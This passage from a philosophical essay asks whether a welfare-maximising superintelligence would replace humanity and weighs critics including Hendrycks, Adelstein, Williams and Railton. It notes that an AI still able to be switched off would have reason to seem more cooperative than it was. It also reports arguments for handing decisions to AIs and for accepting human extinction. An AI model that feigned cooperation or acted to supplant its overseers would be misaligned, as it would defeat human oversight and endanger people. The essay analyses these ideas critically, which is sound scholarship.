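Such minds might also be miserable, which lowers their expected welfare. A sensible machine would therefore investigate before acting, because a century's delay would be a small loss compared with filling galaxies with minds that feel nothing or suffer. Investigating would postpone replacement, and might prevent it if the machine never found an answer. The machine could also avoid the question by using biological replacements, such as Knutsson's examples of genetically modified animals and brains in vats.

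*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that consciousness is probably not rare. Many people believe that octopuses and humans are both conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, it may also arise in sophisticated machines. The example is suggestive, but both lines consist of animals with nerve cells, so it is weak evidence about machines made of silicon.

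Even if some machines are conscious, a welfare maximiser has to work out how many minds they contain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that the same hardware and software can serve many roles, which makes it hard to say where one mind ends and the next begins. It also raises the possibility of minds with strong desires and few conscious experiences. A machine that maximised the satisfaction of preferences might give such minds full weight, whereas one that maximised pleasure and minimised suffering would give them very little.

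### The people already here

A machine that satisfies preferences has to count billions of people's wish to go on living. Suppose each of eight billion people's wish to live counts as much as 1,000 satisfied wishes about stars. Eight trillion minds, each with one such satisfied wish, would then carry as much weight as humanity's wish to live, and a machine that can copy minds could soon make more than that. Even if the designer excluded silly preferences, digital minds could want love, knowledge and achievement instead, and get them in virtual worlds using few resources.

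A better defence draws on the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that we have reasons to make people happy but none to create happy people. On this "person-affecting" view, humans lose everything if the machine replaces them, but no one is harmed if it never creates the replacements. If this view is correct, the premise that the goal is total welfare, regardless of who has it, is false.

However, taken strictly, the view gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, since our choices now affect who will be born. It also stops protecting us once super-beneficiaries exist, because their interests then count as much as anyone's. Shulman and Bostrom write that a simple utilitarian would at that point have to transfer everything to them and "let humanity perish", unless humans were still useful. A single digital mind might be enough to start this transfer, since it could use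 more and more hardware to run faster. The philosopher Nicholas Agar therefore argues that we should not create such beings. This is good advice for humans, but a machine that already maximises total welfare would not follow it.

### Restraint and acceptance

People with different goals usually do better by compromising than by fighting, and Knutsson thinks this gives both kinds of utilitarian a strong reason not to kill everyone. This reason weakens as an agent becomes more powerful. A superintelligence without rivals would have little to gain from compromising with us. One that humans could still switch off would have a reason to seem more cooperative than it was.

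Knutsson also discusses a more unusual argument. A very large universe may contain many agents that reason alike but want different things. If one of them decides to wipe out those who stand in its way, its decision is evidence that others will do the same to beings it cares about, so it may expect a better result if it holds back. This gives even an unrivalled machine a reason for restraint, but only if it accepts a disputed theory of rational choice and believes that enough similar agents exist.

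Hare defends utilitarianism by arguing that utilitarians should bring people up to recoil from killing the innocent. This does not answer the objection, because by utilitarian standards the killing would still be right whenever it produced the most welfare. Knutsson adds that a utilitarian would most want to calculate the consequences when the stakes are huge.

Moral uncertainty may help more. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who thinks it would probably be best to give super-beneficiaries everything should still set something aside for existing humans, in case that is wrong. They acknowledge that another way of handling uncertainty, multiplying each theory's probability by the value at stake, can give the opposite answer. Suppose you give total utilitarianism a 10% chance of being true, and think 1,000 units of value are at stake if it is true and 1 unit if it is false. Replacement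 then scores 100 and keeping humans scores 0.9. A machine built with a fixed goal would not take moral uncertainty into account at all unless its designers programmed it to.

Finally, one can accept the conclusion. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. Shiller concludes that if we can design artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the planet's resources. Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, argues that nothing better could happen to us or to Earth's other living things. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, in Knutsson's translation, imagines a night sky in which every point of light is "a blissful robot".

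These writers' view is easiest to accept if the replacement is peaceful, with people living out their lives and having fewer children. Tännsjö compares it to each generation making room for the next. But a maximiser would wait for us to die of old age only if waiting produced at least as much welfare as killing us. If our food and energy could support a thousand times as much welfare elsewhere, each year of waiting would reduce the total.

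### Leaving humans a share

The universe is large, and humans could live well on a tiny part of it. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01%. Let 1 be the total welfare if humans had everything, and suppose the other minds are 1,000 times as efficient:

| Who gets the resources | Humans' welfare | Others' welfare | Total |
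|---|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The other minds get everything | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Humans get 0.01% | 0.0001 | 999.9 | 999.9001 |

Sharing achieves 99.99% of the highest possible total and may also be very good for humans. The table assumes that our welfare rises in proportion to our resources, but a small share of an astronomical fortune may give people almost everything they want. Shulman and Bostrom guess that, from an ordinary human point of view, a 0.01% share could be at least 90% as desirable as having everything.

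A maximiser would still refuse this compromise. Leaving humans their share would lower the other minds' welfare by 0.1 and raise humans' by 0.0001. However little humans needed, the same resources would do a thousand times as much good if they went to the other minds. The compromise is attractive to people choosing a machine's goal, but it does not follow from the goal of maximising total welfare.

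Bostrom's 2014 book proposes a smaller share. The AI could turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but set aside the Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive for billions of years. A hundred billion galaxies would remain for pleasure, so the preserve would take about a billionth of one percent of the total, whereas 0.01% would be ten million galaxies. Bostrom was inclined to prefer this option even if hedonistic utilitarianism is true and the preserve is therefore morally wrong. He thought one could have this preference and still give morality great weight.

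Häggström disagrees, because the decision to keep the preserve changes only what happens in the Milky Way, so events elsewhere should not affect how we judge it. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings, when the galaxy could have held 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By utilitarian standards, keeping it would be far worse than every other immoral act in history. Calling the loss a small fraction of the total is like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and objects only to combining it with great weight on a morality under which the preserve is wrong.

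The objection is right about anyone who accepts total utilitarianism, because that view ranks outcomes by total welfare, not by the fraction of the possible welfare they achieve. Fractions make more sense as a way to compromise between moral views. Suppose a designer gives equal weight to total utilitarianism and to a view on which only humans matter, and scores each option as a fraction of the best outcome under each view. Giving humans everything scores 0.001 on the utilitarian view and 1 on the human-only view, giving the other minds everything scores 1 and 0, and sharing scores 0.9999 and 0.9. The averages are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.95, so sharing wins easily. This result depends on scoring both views from 0 to 1, and a utilitarian could object that doing so treats the loss of 10⁴⁵ lives as negligible.

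A compromise would also have to last, and humans would soon be a small minority among faster and more capable minds, any of which might want the remaining 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. Designing minds to consent to our privileges is uncomfortable, as editing children's genes to make them obedient would be. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas a child has a natural default, and that these minds might feel no inner conflict about their preferences. This reply is less convincing because the people choosing the preferences would benefit from them.

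### Group prioritarianism

In 2024 the philosopher Frank Hong found that the best-known theories of value based on welfare do not give humans a share without some outside compromise. Hong considers replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare, using no more resources. If every such replacement is an improvement, we can repeat it until no humans are left, and each world will be better than the one before.

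Total and average welfare both rise at each step. Giving priority to the worse off does not change the result. If we add up the square roots of welfare, a human at 81 contributes 9, while ten beings at 8,100 contribute 90 each, or 900 together. Ignoring welfare above the human maximum does not change the result either, because ten beings at that maximum still count for more than one human.

A strict person-affecting view blocks the steps, but only by treating the populations as incomparable. It cannot rank them as equally good, because if a world with an extra being were exactly as good as the world without it, making that being happier would produce a world better than the original, although nobody in the original had gained. Since the populations are incomparable, the view also cannot imply that a world without humans is worse.

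Hong's remedy is "group prioritarianism", which gives priority to groups with less welfare rather than to individuals. We add up the welfare within each group, apply a function that rises more and more slowly, and then add the results. Let x be the percentage of resources that goes to humans and y the percentage that goes to minds 1,000 times as efficient. With square roots, the value of the world is

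√x + √(1,000y), where x + y = 100

At the best division, moving a little from one group to the other doesn't change total welfare. This happens when y = 1,000x, so humans get 1/1,001 of the total, or about 0.1%. If the other minds were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%, the share that Shulman and Bostrom suggested. With logarithms instead of square roots, the best division is half each, however efficient the others are.

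So humanity survives under the formula, but the theory doesn't settle which function to use, and that choice determines whether we get a thousandth of the universe or half of it. The theory also has to specify what counts as a group. If everyone belongs to one group, it becomes total utilitarianism, and if everyone is a group of one, it becomes ordinary priority for the worse off. Hong suggests that the groups that matter are those that help explain large differences in welfare, which would include humans and super-beneficiaries.

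Counting groups can imply that oppression is an improvement. Suppose a population has a total welfare of 1,000, whose square root is about 32. If we create two groups by oppressing bald people very slightly, each group has a welfare of about 500, and the two square roots add up to nearly 45. To avoid this result, Hong declines to compare worlds that contain different groups. The drawback is that creating a group by oppression is then not worse either, and a world with only humans is neither better nor worse than one with humans and super-beneficiaries.

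Hong accepts another unwelcome result, which involves a few fabulously happy royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the second group has more total welfare, the theory can rank adding one royal with a merely acceptable life above doubling the welfare of everyone in the second group. Hong thinks such results may be worth accepting for the sake of human survival. But the theory protects humans only as a group. A machine could increase the group's welfare by killing everyone alive today and raising happier humans in our place.

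### The dispute over AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 article for AI Frontiers, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks alleges that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean heavily that way. He allows that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction, but he fears they would accept a risk of it. If the public voted to keep AIs under human control, for example, utilitarians might see this as a terrible loss for future AIs and release systems that could take over, hoping that humans would survive.

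Hendrycks also objects that the 0.01% compromise leaves humans "in a terrarium" and shows whom utilitarians would choose if they could not save both. The arithmetic above supports the second point. The first is less convincing, since ten million galaxies would give humans a great deal of room.

The evidence about companies is much weaker than the argument about the theory. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that roughly one AI professional in ten would accept human extinction because they think morally superior AIs would make the universe better. This is one person's estimate, and someone could think AI morally superior without being a utilitarian. The essay also describes friendships, marriages and a shared house that connect staff at Anthropic with founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. These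 ties don't show that any of these people would risk human extinction.

Some prominent people welcome a handover to AI, though not for the sake of welfare. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession". According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Hendrycks groups such people with "accelerationists", who want more intelligence and energy use in the universe. He cites Critch's estimate that about 5% of AI professionals would accept extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks considers utilitarians more dangerous than accelerationists because their view sounds kind and they can discuss it openly.

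The Effective Altruism Forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* began with a post recommending the essay as well informed. One reply called effective altruists almost obsessively worried about human extinction. It added that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs may have no welfare, may suffer, or may not create a good future. These reasons are sound, but they would not apply if AIs turned out to have good lives and create a good future.

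The same commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because people dislike its conclusions, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked them too. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting our reactions when we benefit from them, but it is imperfect. People who object to replacement are objecting to their own deaths rather than defending power over others, as slave owners were.

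Another participant argued that anyone who wants a flourishing artificial successor still has to solve the alignment problem, since an AI with arbitrary goals would not aim at anyone's welfare. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes this, which gives Hendrycks some support. An AI that wanted only paperclips might be conscious and enjoy making them, while many humans would use their resources for themselves or to preserve nature rather than to create happy minds. The post concludes that, for a total utilitarian, work on aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral. It adds that unaligned AIs might be preferable on utilitarian grounds, even if humans went extinct, if they produced welfare more efficiently.

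On that reasoning, utilitarians have strong reasons to prevent an asteroid from killing us, because it would leave an empty universe, whereas an AI that killed us might leave a thriving civilisation of AIs. The post's author therefore thinks that a long delay to make AI safer is clearly worthwhile only if the survival of the human species matters in itself, and finds that view unconvincing. One forum post cannot show how common such views are in AI companies, but it does show that critics did not invent the step from the theory to policy.

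Hendrycks wants the government to block utilitarian influence in AI companies once AI can do more of the research. He also proposes a theory called Eigenism, which gives more weight to those we are closely connected with. In November 2026, Connor Williams repeated the charge that effective altruism is too open to handing the future to AI, and called on humanists to take the lead, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*.

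### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

Hendrycks's clearest example of a utilitarian who favours such a handover is the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. In his June 2026 essay *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Adelstein argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The AIs would study moral philosophy and change their values when they found good arguments, rather than pursue a fixed utilitarian goal. Humans have changed their values in this way only slowly and often too late.

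Adelstein expects such AIs to be wiser, kinder and faster than we are. Humans have a long record of moral disasters that seemed normal at the time, and almost all the sentient beings of the future may be digital minds, which we could easily neglect. Adelstein guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody steers by moral reasoning would have less than a tenth of the compromise's value. If so, leaving humans in charge could lose more than 99% of the future's potential value.

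Adelstein argues that keeping a human veto would not be enough, just as letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. In chess, though, we can check who wins. Adelstein suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests to find out whether an AI is good at moral reasoning, but philosophers themselves disagree about population ethics. If an AI said that total utilitarianism was true, we would have no comparable way to check whether it was right.

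The essay sets several conditions for any handover. There should first be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and they should have coherent values, remain willing to change them and have done well with less important decisions. If a handover happened early, there should be a legal way to reverse it. Governments could also require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, so that no company could impose its own values. These conditions answer the charge of recklessness fairly well, but they help less if the AIs are working properly and conclude that the argument for replacement is sound.

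To guard against that, Adelstein proposes a deal in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while the AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so both sides could get nearly everything they want. But Adelstein also argues that if moral truth and human preferences conflict, we should follow the truth. An AI that agreed and came to believe in total utilitarianism would have the same objection to leaving us the solar system that Häggström had to the Milky Way preserve. It would keep the deal only if it valued keeping its word more than the extra welfare, or if humans could still enforce the deal.

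## Whether such an AI would ignore love, loyalty and special ties

An AI that let humanity survive might still not care about the bonds between particular people. Critics who fear this tend to make three complaints at once: that the AI would have no feelings, that it would give no extra weight to the people we love, and that it would value our ties only for the welfare they bring.

A lack of feelings is not a fault of utilitarianism, since an AI that followed a list of moral rules, or protected families above everything else, might also feel nothing. An AI capable of affection could still maximise total welfare. Feelings matter if we want the AI as a friend, but they matter much less if it runs a hospital, where a patient is better off with an unfeeling machine that gives her the right drug than with a devoted one that gives her the wrong one.

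Equal weight does follow from utilitarianism. Hendrycks's essay for AI Frontiers mentions two people Peter Singer admires. The physician Paul Farmer thought it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own daughter more than other children, and the philanthropist Zell Kravinsky said he "would not let many children die so my kids could live". Many parents find this attitude chilling, though it is less obviously chilling in a machine, which has no children.

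Welfarism also implies that our ties would count only as a means to welfare, as critics complain. This makes little practical difference among humans, since few people are happy without friends or family, but a superintelligence might find a way to make people happy without them.

### Godwin's fire

The classic case of giving everyone's interests equal weight is the fire in William Godwin's *Political Justice* (1793). Godwin argued that a bystander who can save only one person should save Archbishop Fénelon rather than a chambermaid, even if she is the bystander's mother. He set the fire when Fénelon was conceiving his novel *Telemachus*, so the book's future readers would also benefit from the rescue. Godwin asked "what magic is then in the pronoun 'my'" that it should overturn an impartial judgement.

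Godwin later changed the chambermaid into a valet and the mother into a father, but this probably reassured few readers. In 1799, after a short marriage that ended with Mary Wollstonecraft's death, he wrote that private affections are inseparable from human nature and compatible with a strong sense of justice. He had come to see them as part of a good character, and the modern utilitarian defence starts from roughly the same view.

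Suppose a rescue robot reaches the fire. Ana's son is in one room and two strangers are in another, and the robot has time to clear only one. Most of us would accept that the robot should save the two strangers, even if we think that Ana should go to her son, because she is his mother and the robot has no such tie to him.

The case changes if the robot cannot enter the building but controls its doors, and Ana is already running towards her son. A robot that maximised welfare would lock his door and open the other one, unless her grief and the alarm of other parents outweighed the extra life saved. Someone could accept the robot's own impartiality and still object to this, because a powerful impartial agent can prevent everyone else from favouring the people close to them.

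### Williams on integrity

The British philosopher Bernard Williams did most to develop the objection from attachment. He argued in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973) that utilitarianism cannot make sense of integrity, by which he meant living by the commitments that shape a person's life.

In one of his examples, George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George strongly opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. George's family needs the money, and his half-hearted work would do less harm than his rival's. By a utilitarian calculation, he should therefore take the job.

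A utilitarian can count George's distress at working there. Williams thought this missed the point, since the work distresses George only because he thinks it is wrong. George has built his life around this commitment, but utilitarianism treats it as one satisfaction among many, to be given up whenever other people's projects mean that doing so would produce more satisfaction overall.

This objection concerns what a theory demands of the person who follows it, so Grau argues that it loses much of its force against a robot built without commitments. But George would still have his commitments if an AI allocated the jobs. The AI might send him to the laboratory for the same reason that a utilitarian would tell him to go. It could also talk him out of his objection to the weapons first, which would score higher by utilitarian standards because he would go cheerfully, but would be worse for his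 integrity.

### One thought too many

Williams's later essay "Persons, Character and Morality" discusses a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers try to justify his saving her by saying that a man may save his wife in such situations. Williams replied that this gives the man "one thought too many", because his wife might hope that his only thought would be that she was his wife.

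The man would save the same number of people either way, so utilitarianism permits him to save his wife. It may even favour saving her, because he would suffer if she died. Williams objected to how the man reaches his decision. Someone who first checks that love is permissible, or that it produces good results, does not love in quite the way we want to be loved.

Peter Railton, an American philosopher, gave the best-known utilitarian reply in "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984). He described a husband, Juan, who is unusually attentive to his wife, Linda. When a friend remarks on this, Juan says that he loves her and that, after all they have been through, doing things for her is almost a part of him. Juan also believes that marriages like theirs make the world better. This belief does not prompt his kindness, but he would try to live differently if he came to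 think his way of life was morally indefensible.

Railton called someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan judges his life as a whole by its results but does not choose each act by calculating them. Railton accepted that the best character for Juan to have will sometimes make him act wrongly. For example, Juan and Linda work in different cities, and when she is feeling low he spends money on an extra trip to see her. Oxfam might have used that money to build a well in a village that needed one. Giving it away might have been the right act by utilitarian standards, but a man able to do so at that moment would care less about Linda and might do less good over a lifetime.

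This seems to me a good answer for humans. Juan can love his wife for her own sake and still be a utilitarian, much as someone can love playing music and still think it right to stop when the neighbours are ill.

### The same happiness without the ties

Railton's reply works only because Juan cannot suspend his love for a weekend. A superintelligence that could rewrite its own dispositions might be able to. If it could become indifferent to Linda while it paid for the well and then become devoted to her again, it would have no reason to keep a character that makes it act wrongly. It would be close to Hare's archangel, which does not need such feelings.

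Such an AI might keep its loyalties because people who could inspect it would trust a fixed loyalty more than one it could switch off, and their trust might do more good than the AI could do by occasionally setting a loyalty aside. This holds only while people can inspect the AI and it needs their cooperation.

Railton's reply also concerns the attachments of the person who acts. It offers nothing to protect Juan and Linda's marriage from a third party who cares only about welfare. Suppose that Ana and an old friend each get 6 points of welfare from their friendship, and that an AI could give each of them a new companion worth 7 points. They do not have time for both. What the AI does depends on its theory of welfare:

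- If welfare is pleasure, it replaces the old friend. An artificial companion that feels nothing will do, provided that Ana enjoys its company more.
- If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, Ana's wish to keep this particular friend counts against the change. The AI may have to leave the two alone, unless it can change what they want.
- If welfare is a list of goods that includes friendship, a companion that only imitates a friend is a poor substitute. But the AI could introduce Ana and her friend to other people who suit them better.

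The list is the most promising option for a utilitarian, and Railton preferred a theory of value with several basic goods, including solidarity. An AI with such a list would value friendship as more than a source of pleasure. But it would still break up one friendship to create two equally good ones, because it values friendship in general. Ana values her particular friend and would not exchange him for a slightly better match, just as she would not exchange her son for a slightly happier boy.

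A designer could add a bonus for keeping existing relationships. If the bonus were 2 points per relationship, the AI would leave Ana and her friend alone until it found companions worth more than 8 points. A bonus that no improvement could exceed would protect them fully, but the AI would no longer be maximising welfare in any ordinary sense. It would also have to preserve bad marriages, unless the designer found a way to tell which ties deserve protection.

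Railton's reply defends a utilitarian who loves their spouse, but it doesn't extend to a utilitarian superintelligence. It relies on love being the surest way for people like us to do good, and that link between love and doing good would no longer hold if a machine could produce the same happiness by other means.

### An AI that serves everyone

If an AI is to have attachments, someone has to decide whom it will be attached to. An AI that governs a hospital system or a country has a role that calls for impartiality, as a judge does.

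In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin defended utilitarianism by distinguishing public from private roles. He granted that it is an unattractive guide to private life, but argued that its vices there become virtues in public office. For example, the impartiality that would make a father cold towards his daughter makes a housing officer honest.

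Goodin's argument also relied on officials knowing little about individuals. A minister who sets a speed limit knows roughly how many lives it will save, but not whose. He cannot adjust the rule to suit each driver, so he must choose and publish general policies. People can then plan around the rules, and the minister has little opportunity to sacrifice one innocent person for the rest. Limiting a utilitarian to general rules therefore removes much of what frightens people about utilitarianism.

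A superintelligence would have an official's responsibilities without an official's ignorance of individual people. It might know Ana, her friend and her son better than they know themselves, and could make a separate policy for each. The argument that it should be impartial would still apply, but not the argument that it would be harmless.

Public officials can also be impartial without requiring everyone else to be. A marriage registrar, for example, treats all couples alike while helping each couple form a special tie. An AI could similarly give everyone a fair share of resources and let them spend it on the people they love. Utilitarians might support this arrangement, since parents usually know their own children best. But a utilitarian AI would keep it only while it produced the most welfare. If the AI came to know the children better than their parents did, it would have a reason to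 redirect the resources.

### An AI that serves its owner

Most people who buy a household robot will want it to be on their side. In *Human Compatible*, Russell discusses a loyal robot, Robbie, who pays attention only to the preferences of his owner, Harriet. If she is indifferent to other people, he may steal for her from online bank accounts. Making her liable for his crimes would not solve the problem, because he would take care not to get caught. Even if engineers could prevent him from committing crimes, he would jump queues and find many other legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense. Russell notes that humans mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the moral point of the rules or because they are not ingenious enough to find them.

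If Robbie instead cares about everybody equally, he may tell Harriet, when she comes home tired and hungry, that he is leaving to help strangers abroad who need him more. This is hard to fault morally, but Russell points out that nobody would buy such a robot, so the strangers would get no help either. He suggests giving Robbie some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to the price she paid, and having society compensate her when it wants his services for others.

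The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2020 review titled *Russell's Human Compatible*, objects that giving Harriet any extra weight would again tempt Robbie to steal for her. The arithmetic supports him. If Robbie gives her twice the weight of anyone else, he has a reason to take something from a stranger whenever the stranger's loss is less than twice her gain. He would be worse still if he were completely loyal to her.

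Hanson nevertheless favours loyal machines. He thinks Russell imagines a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If almost everyone had one, in his view, the other robots would watch for cheating and act together to discourage it, and smart robot servants would cause no more trouble than smart human servants do.

This argument is persuasive for a world of roughly equal machines, but not for one in which a superintelligence has no rivals and its owner in effect rules everyone else. It may also not reassure people who have an older robot or none. Hanson doubts that we know enough about future AI to plan for a superintelligence without rivals, and he mentions that there may instead be many limited services, none with global reach. If AI does not develop that way, loyalty to one owner looks considerably more dangerous than universal benevolence.

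Human professionals can be loyal without assigning weights to different people's interests. A solicitor works for her client without counting a stranger's interests as half or a tenth as important as his, but she will not forge a document for him. Designers who want a loyal but decent machine would probably have to copy this combination, both deciding whom the machine serves and limiting what it may do to other people.

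### Taking humanity's side

Humanity is the largest group to which most of us feel attached. Utilitarians have often compared a preference for one's own species to racism, and the comparison matters more if AIs can replace us.

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams rejected the comparison between favoring humans and racism. He denied that humans are important from the point of view of the universe, since he thought there was no such point of view. But he argued that our practices of giving and asking for reasons are human ones, and that within them "it's a human being" is a reason by itself. He thought racism works differently, because racists have usually felt the need to invent further claims, for instance that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous.

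He then imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that things would go better in this part of the universe without us. Some humans might be persuaded and help them. Williams thought the only question left to ask was "Which side are you on?"

Singer answered in "Speciesism and Moral Status" (2009) that we have heard this question before, in wars and in racial and religious conflicts, where people use it to make any doubt about their own side look like treason. He is right that loyalty can't settle whether a cause is just. But refusing to help destroy one's own side is different from joining it in attacking others, and the aliens ask us only to give up that refusal. A person can refuse to help exterminate her own group without thinking that it has any right to exterminate another.

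People who oppose replacement by AI often appeal to family. They would not sterilise or kill their relatives to make room for kinder, cleverer and happier people, and they feel the same about their species. When defenders of replacement point out that evolution will change our descendants anyway, opponents can reply that they value each generation in that chain and would mind very much if something cut it off.

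One objection is that the preference is only an instinct. Evolution may also have given us a desire to hurt our rivals, and we do our best to suppress it. This shows that an instinct needs our endorsement before it can guide us, but most people do endorse their love of their family. A harder problem is that this kind of love gives reasons only to the person who feels it. I can prefer my family to yours without thinking that you should prefer mine. Similarly, humans may have a good reason to resist replacement, but it would not be a reason for an impartial AI to spare them.

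When we ask Williams's question about an AI, we can try to choose the AI's side, because we build it. His argument supports designing it to represent us rather than to judge between us and other possible beings. The argument does not establish how much weight a representative should give those beings once they exist.

Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, fears that utilitarians at AI companies will persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, and that this will become a pretext for putting human needs second. The fear is reasonable if moral standing means that an AI's welfare counts equally with a human's in a utilitarian sum. But we can think that an animal's pain matters without giving the animal a vote or a large share of the national budget, and we could take the same view of a sentient program. A prejudice in favour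 of humans, as Williams understood it, does not require indifference to other beings.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks proposes a general theory of partiality, Eigenism, as an alternative to utilitarianism for both humans and AIs. He directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and CAIS's *AI Safety Research* page gives 1 June 2026 as the date of his paper on it. He suggests that an agent should judge an outcome by adding up everyone's welfare, after multiplying each individual's welfare by that individual's connectedness to the agent:

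S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Here w₁ is the first individual's welfare and c₁ is that individual's connectedness. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same c. Hendrycks wants weights between these extremes that are high for the agent, lower for a spouse or child, and very low for strangers.

To measure connectedness, Hendrycks treats a person as a pattern of information made up of memories, values, habits and relationships. Other people hold parts of this pattern. Your spouse remembers years that nobody else does, and your friends know your jokes. Their connectedness to you depends on how much information they share with your pattern, which information theory calls mutual information. When several people hold the same piece, they split the credit for it equally, following a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing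 the gains from cooperation.

Suppose your pattern consists of ten equal pieces. You alone hold six, you share two with your spouse, and you share the last two with your spouse and a friend. You get credit for 6 + 1 + ⅔ pieces, or about 7.67, while your spouse gets 1 + ⅔ and your friend gets ⅔. Dividing by ten gives connectedness of 0.77 for you, 0.17 for your spouse and 0.07 for your friend, which add up to 1 apart from rounding.

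Nobody can count a real person's pieces, so Hendrycks estimates the figures from how much time people spend together, how private their shared experiences are and how quickly the traces fade. He calls the results illustrative. Some of them, for a typical person with one child, are:

| Who | Connectedness of each | How many | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.577 | one | 0.577 |
| Husband or wife | 0.093 | one | 0.093 |
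| The child | 0.085 | one | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 | one | 0.070 |
| Closest friend | 0.020 | one | 0.020 |
| The family's dog | 0.0038 | one | 0.0038 |
| Colleagues | 0.0026 | 14 | 0.037 |
| Strangers of the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 300 million | 0.0022 |
| Foreign strangers | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.8 billion | 0.0049 |

### The burning building again

Hendrycks tests the theory on a parent who can save either her own child or two strangers from a fire. If all three would have the same amount of welfare ahead of them once saved, and everyone's welfare counts equally, saving the strangers does twice as much good. An egoistic parent would save the child only if she would suffer more from losing it than from the strangers' deaths. Under Hendrycks's estimates, the child has a weight of 0.085 and two strangers of the same culture have a combined weight of 0.000000000015,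 so saving the child counts for nearly six billion times as much.

Most people want this answer, but the margin is alarming. All the strangers in the world have a combined weight of 0.0071, about a twelfth of one child's. So, leaving aside any effect on people she knows, the parent ought to save her child even if every stranger on Earth would die as a result. By the same weights, the family dog counts for more than all 300 million strangers who share her culture.

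Hendrycks argues that we have much stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, because everyone benefits from norms against cruelty and people who break those norms lose the trust of others. These reasons protect strangers from attack, but they give the parent much less reason to save the people in the other room.

The estimates also imply that a parent who could save her child only by dying should normally let the child die, because her own welfare has a weight of 0.577 and the child's has a weight of 0.085. The sacrifice would make sense only if grief would leave her with less than about 15% of the welfare the child would have had if saved. Many parents would die for a child without hesitation, and few of us think they are making a mistake, so this account of love leaves out something central.

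### Similarity, love and copies

Adelstein's most important objection to Eigenism, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, is that similarity is not love. If two people are alike except that one shares my favourite colour, Eigenism gives me slightly more reason to care about that one. It implies that I should save a stranger's child over my own if the stranger's child is psychologically more like me. It also gives me little reason to save a spouse who is very unlike me.

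Hendrycks partly answers this objection through the way he estimates connectedness. It depends mostly on private history, such as conversations and years in the same house, so a shared favourite colour would count for almost nothing and a very different spouse could still count for a lot. But this answer fails for people who have little history with us yet. A child adopted this morning shares hardly any of her new parents' pattern, and Adelstein asks why a baby should count for much at all. He also mentions a spouse with dementia. When she forgets the couple's life together, her connectedness falls, just when many husbands and wives think loyalty matters most.

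Adelstein's deeper point is that Eigenism gives the wrong reason for helping even when it recommends the right act. Hendrycks describes care for others as a form of self-interest that follows from realising how far the self extends. A man who saves his wife because she carries part of his pattern is acting out of concern for himself. A utilitarian would at least save her for her own sake.

Adelstein also calculates that Eigenism makes a person matter 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. The estimates in the table give an even larger ratio, about 916 billion. He infers that his enjoyment of a single meal would matter more than feeding everyone in India. The ratio is hard to defend whether or not he is right about this, which depends on how much each person would gain from being fed. By the same estimates, 1.4 billion foreign strangers have a combined weight of about 0.0009, so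 helping them comes first if each gains more than about 650 times what he gets from his meal. Saving them from starvation might well help them that much, but giving each of them one good dinner would not.

Other objections concern copies. On this view, copies divide the credit for the pattern they share, so each matters less as their number grows. If Bob is being tortured, creating a million copies of him in the same condition makes the situation almost no worse. Adelstein thinks this is obviously wrong. He adds that, on this view, nobody on Earth matters at all if the universe is infinite and contains endless copies of us.

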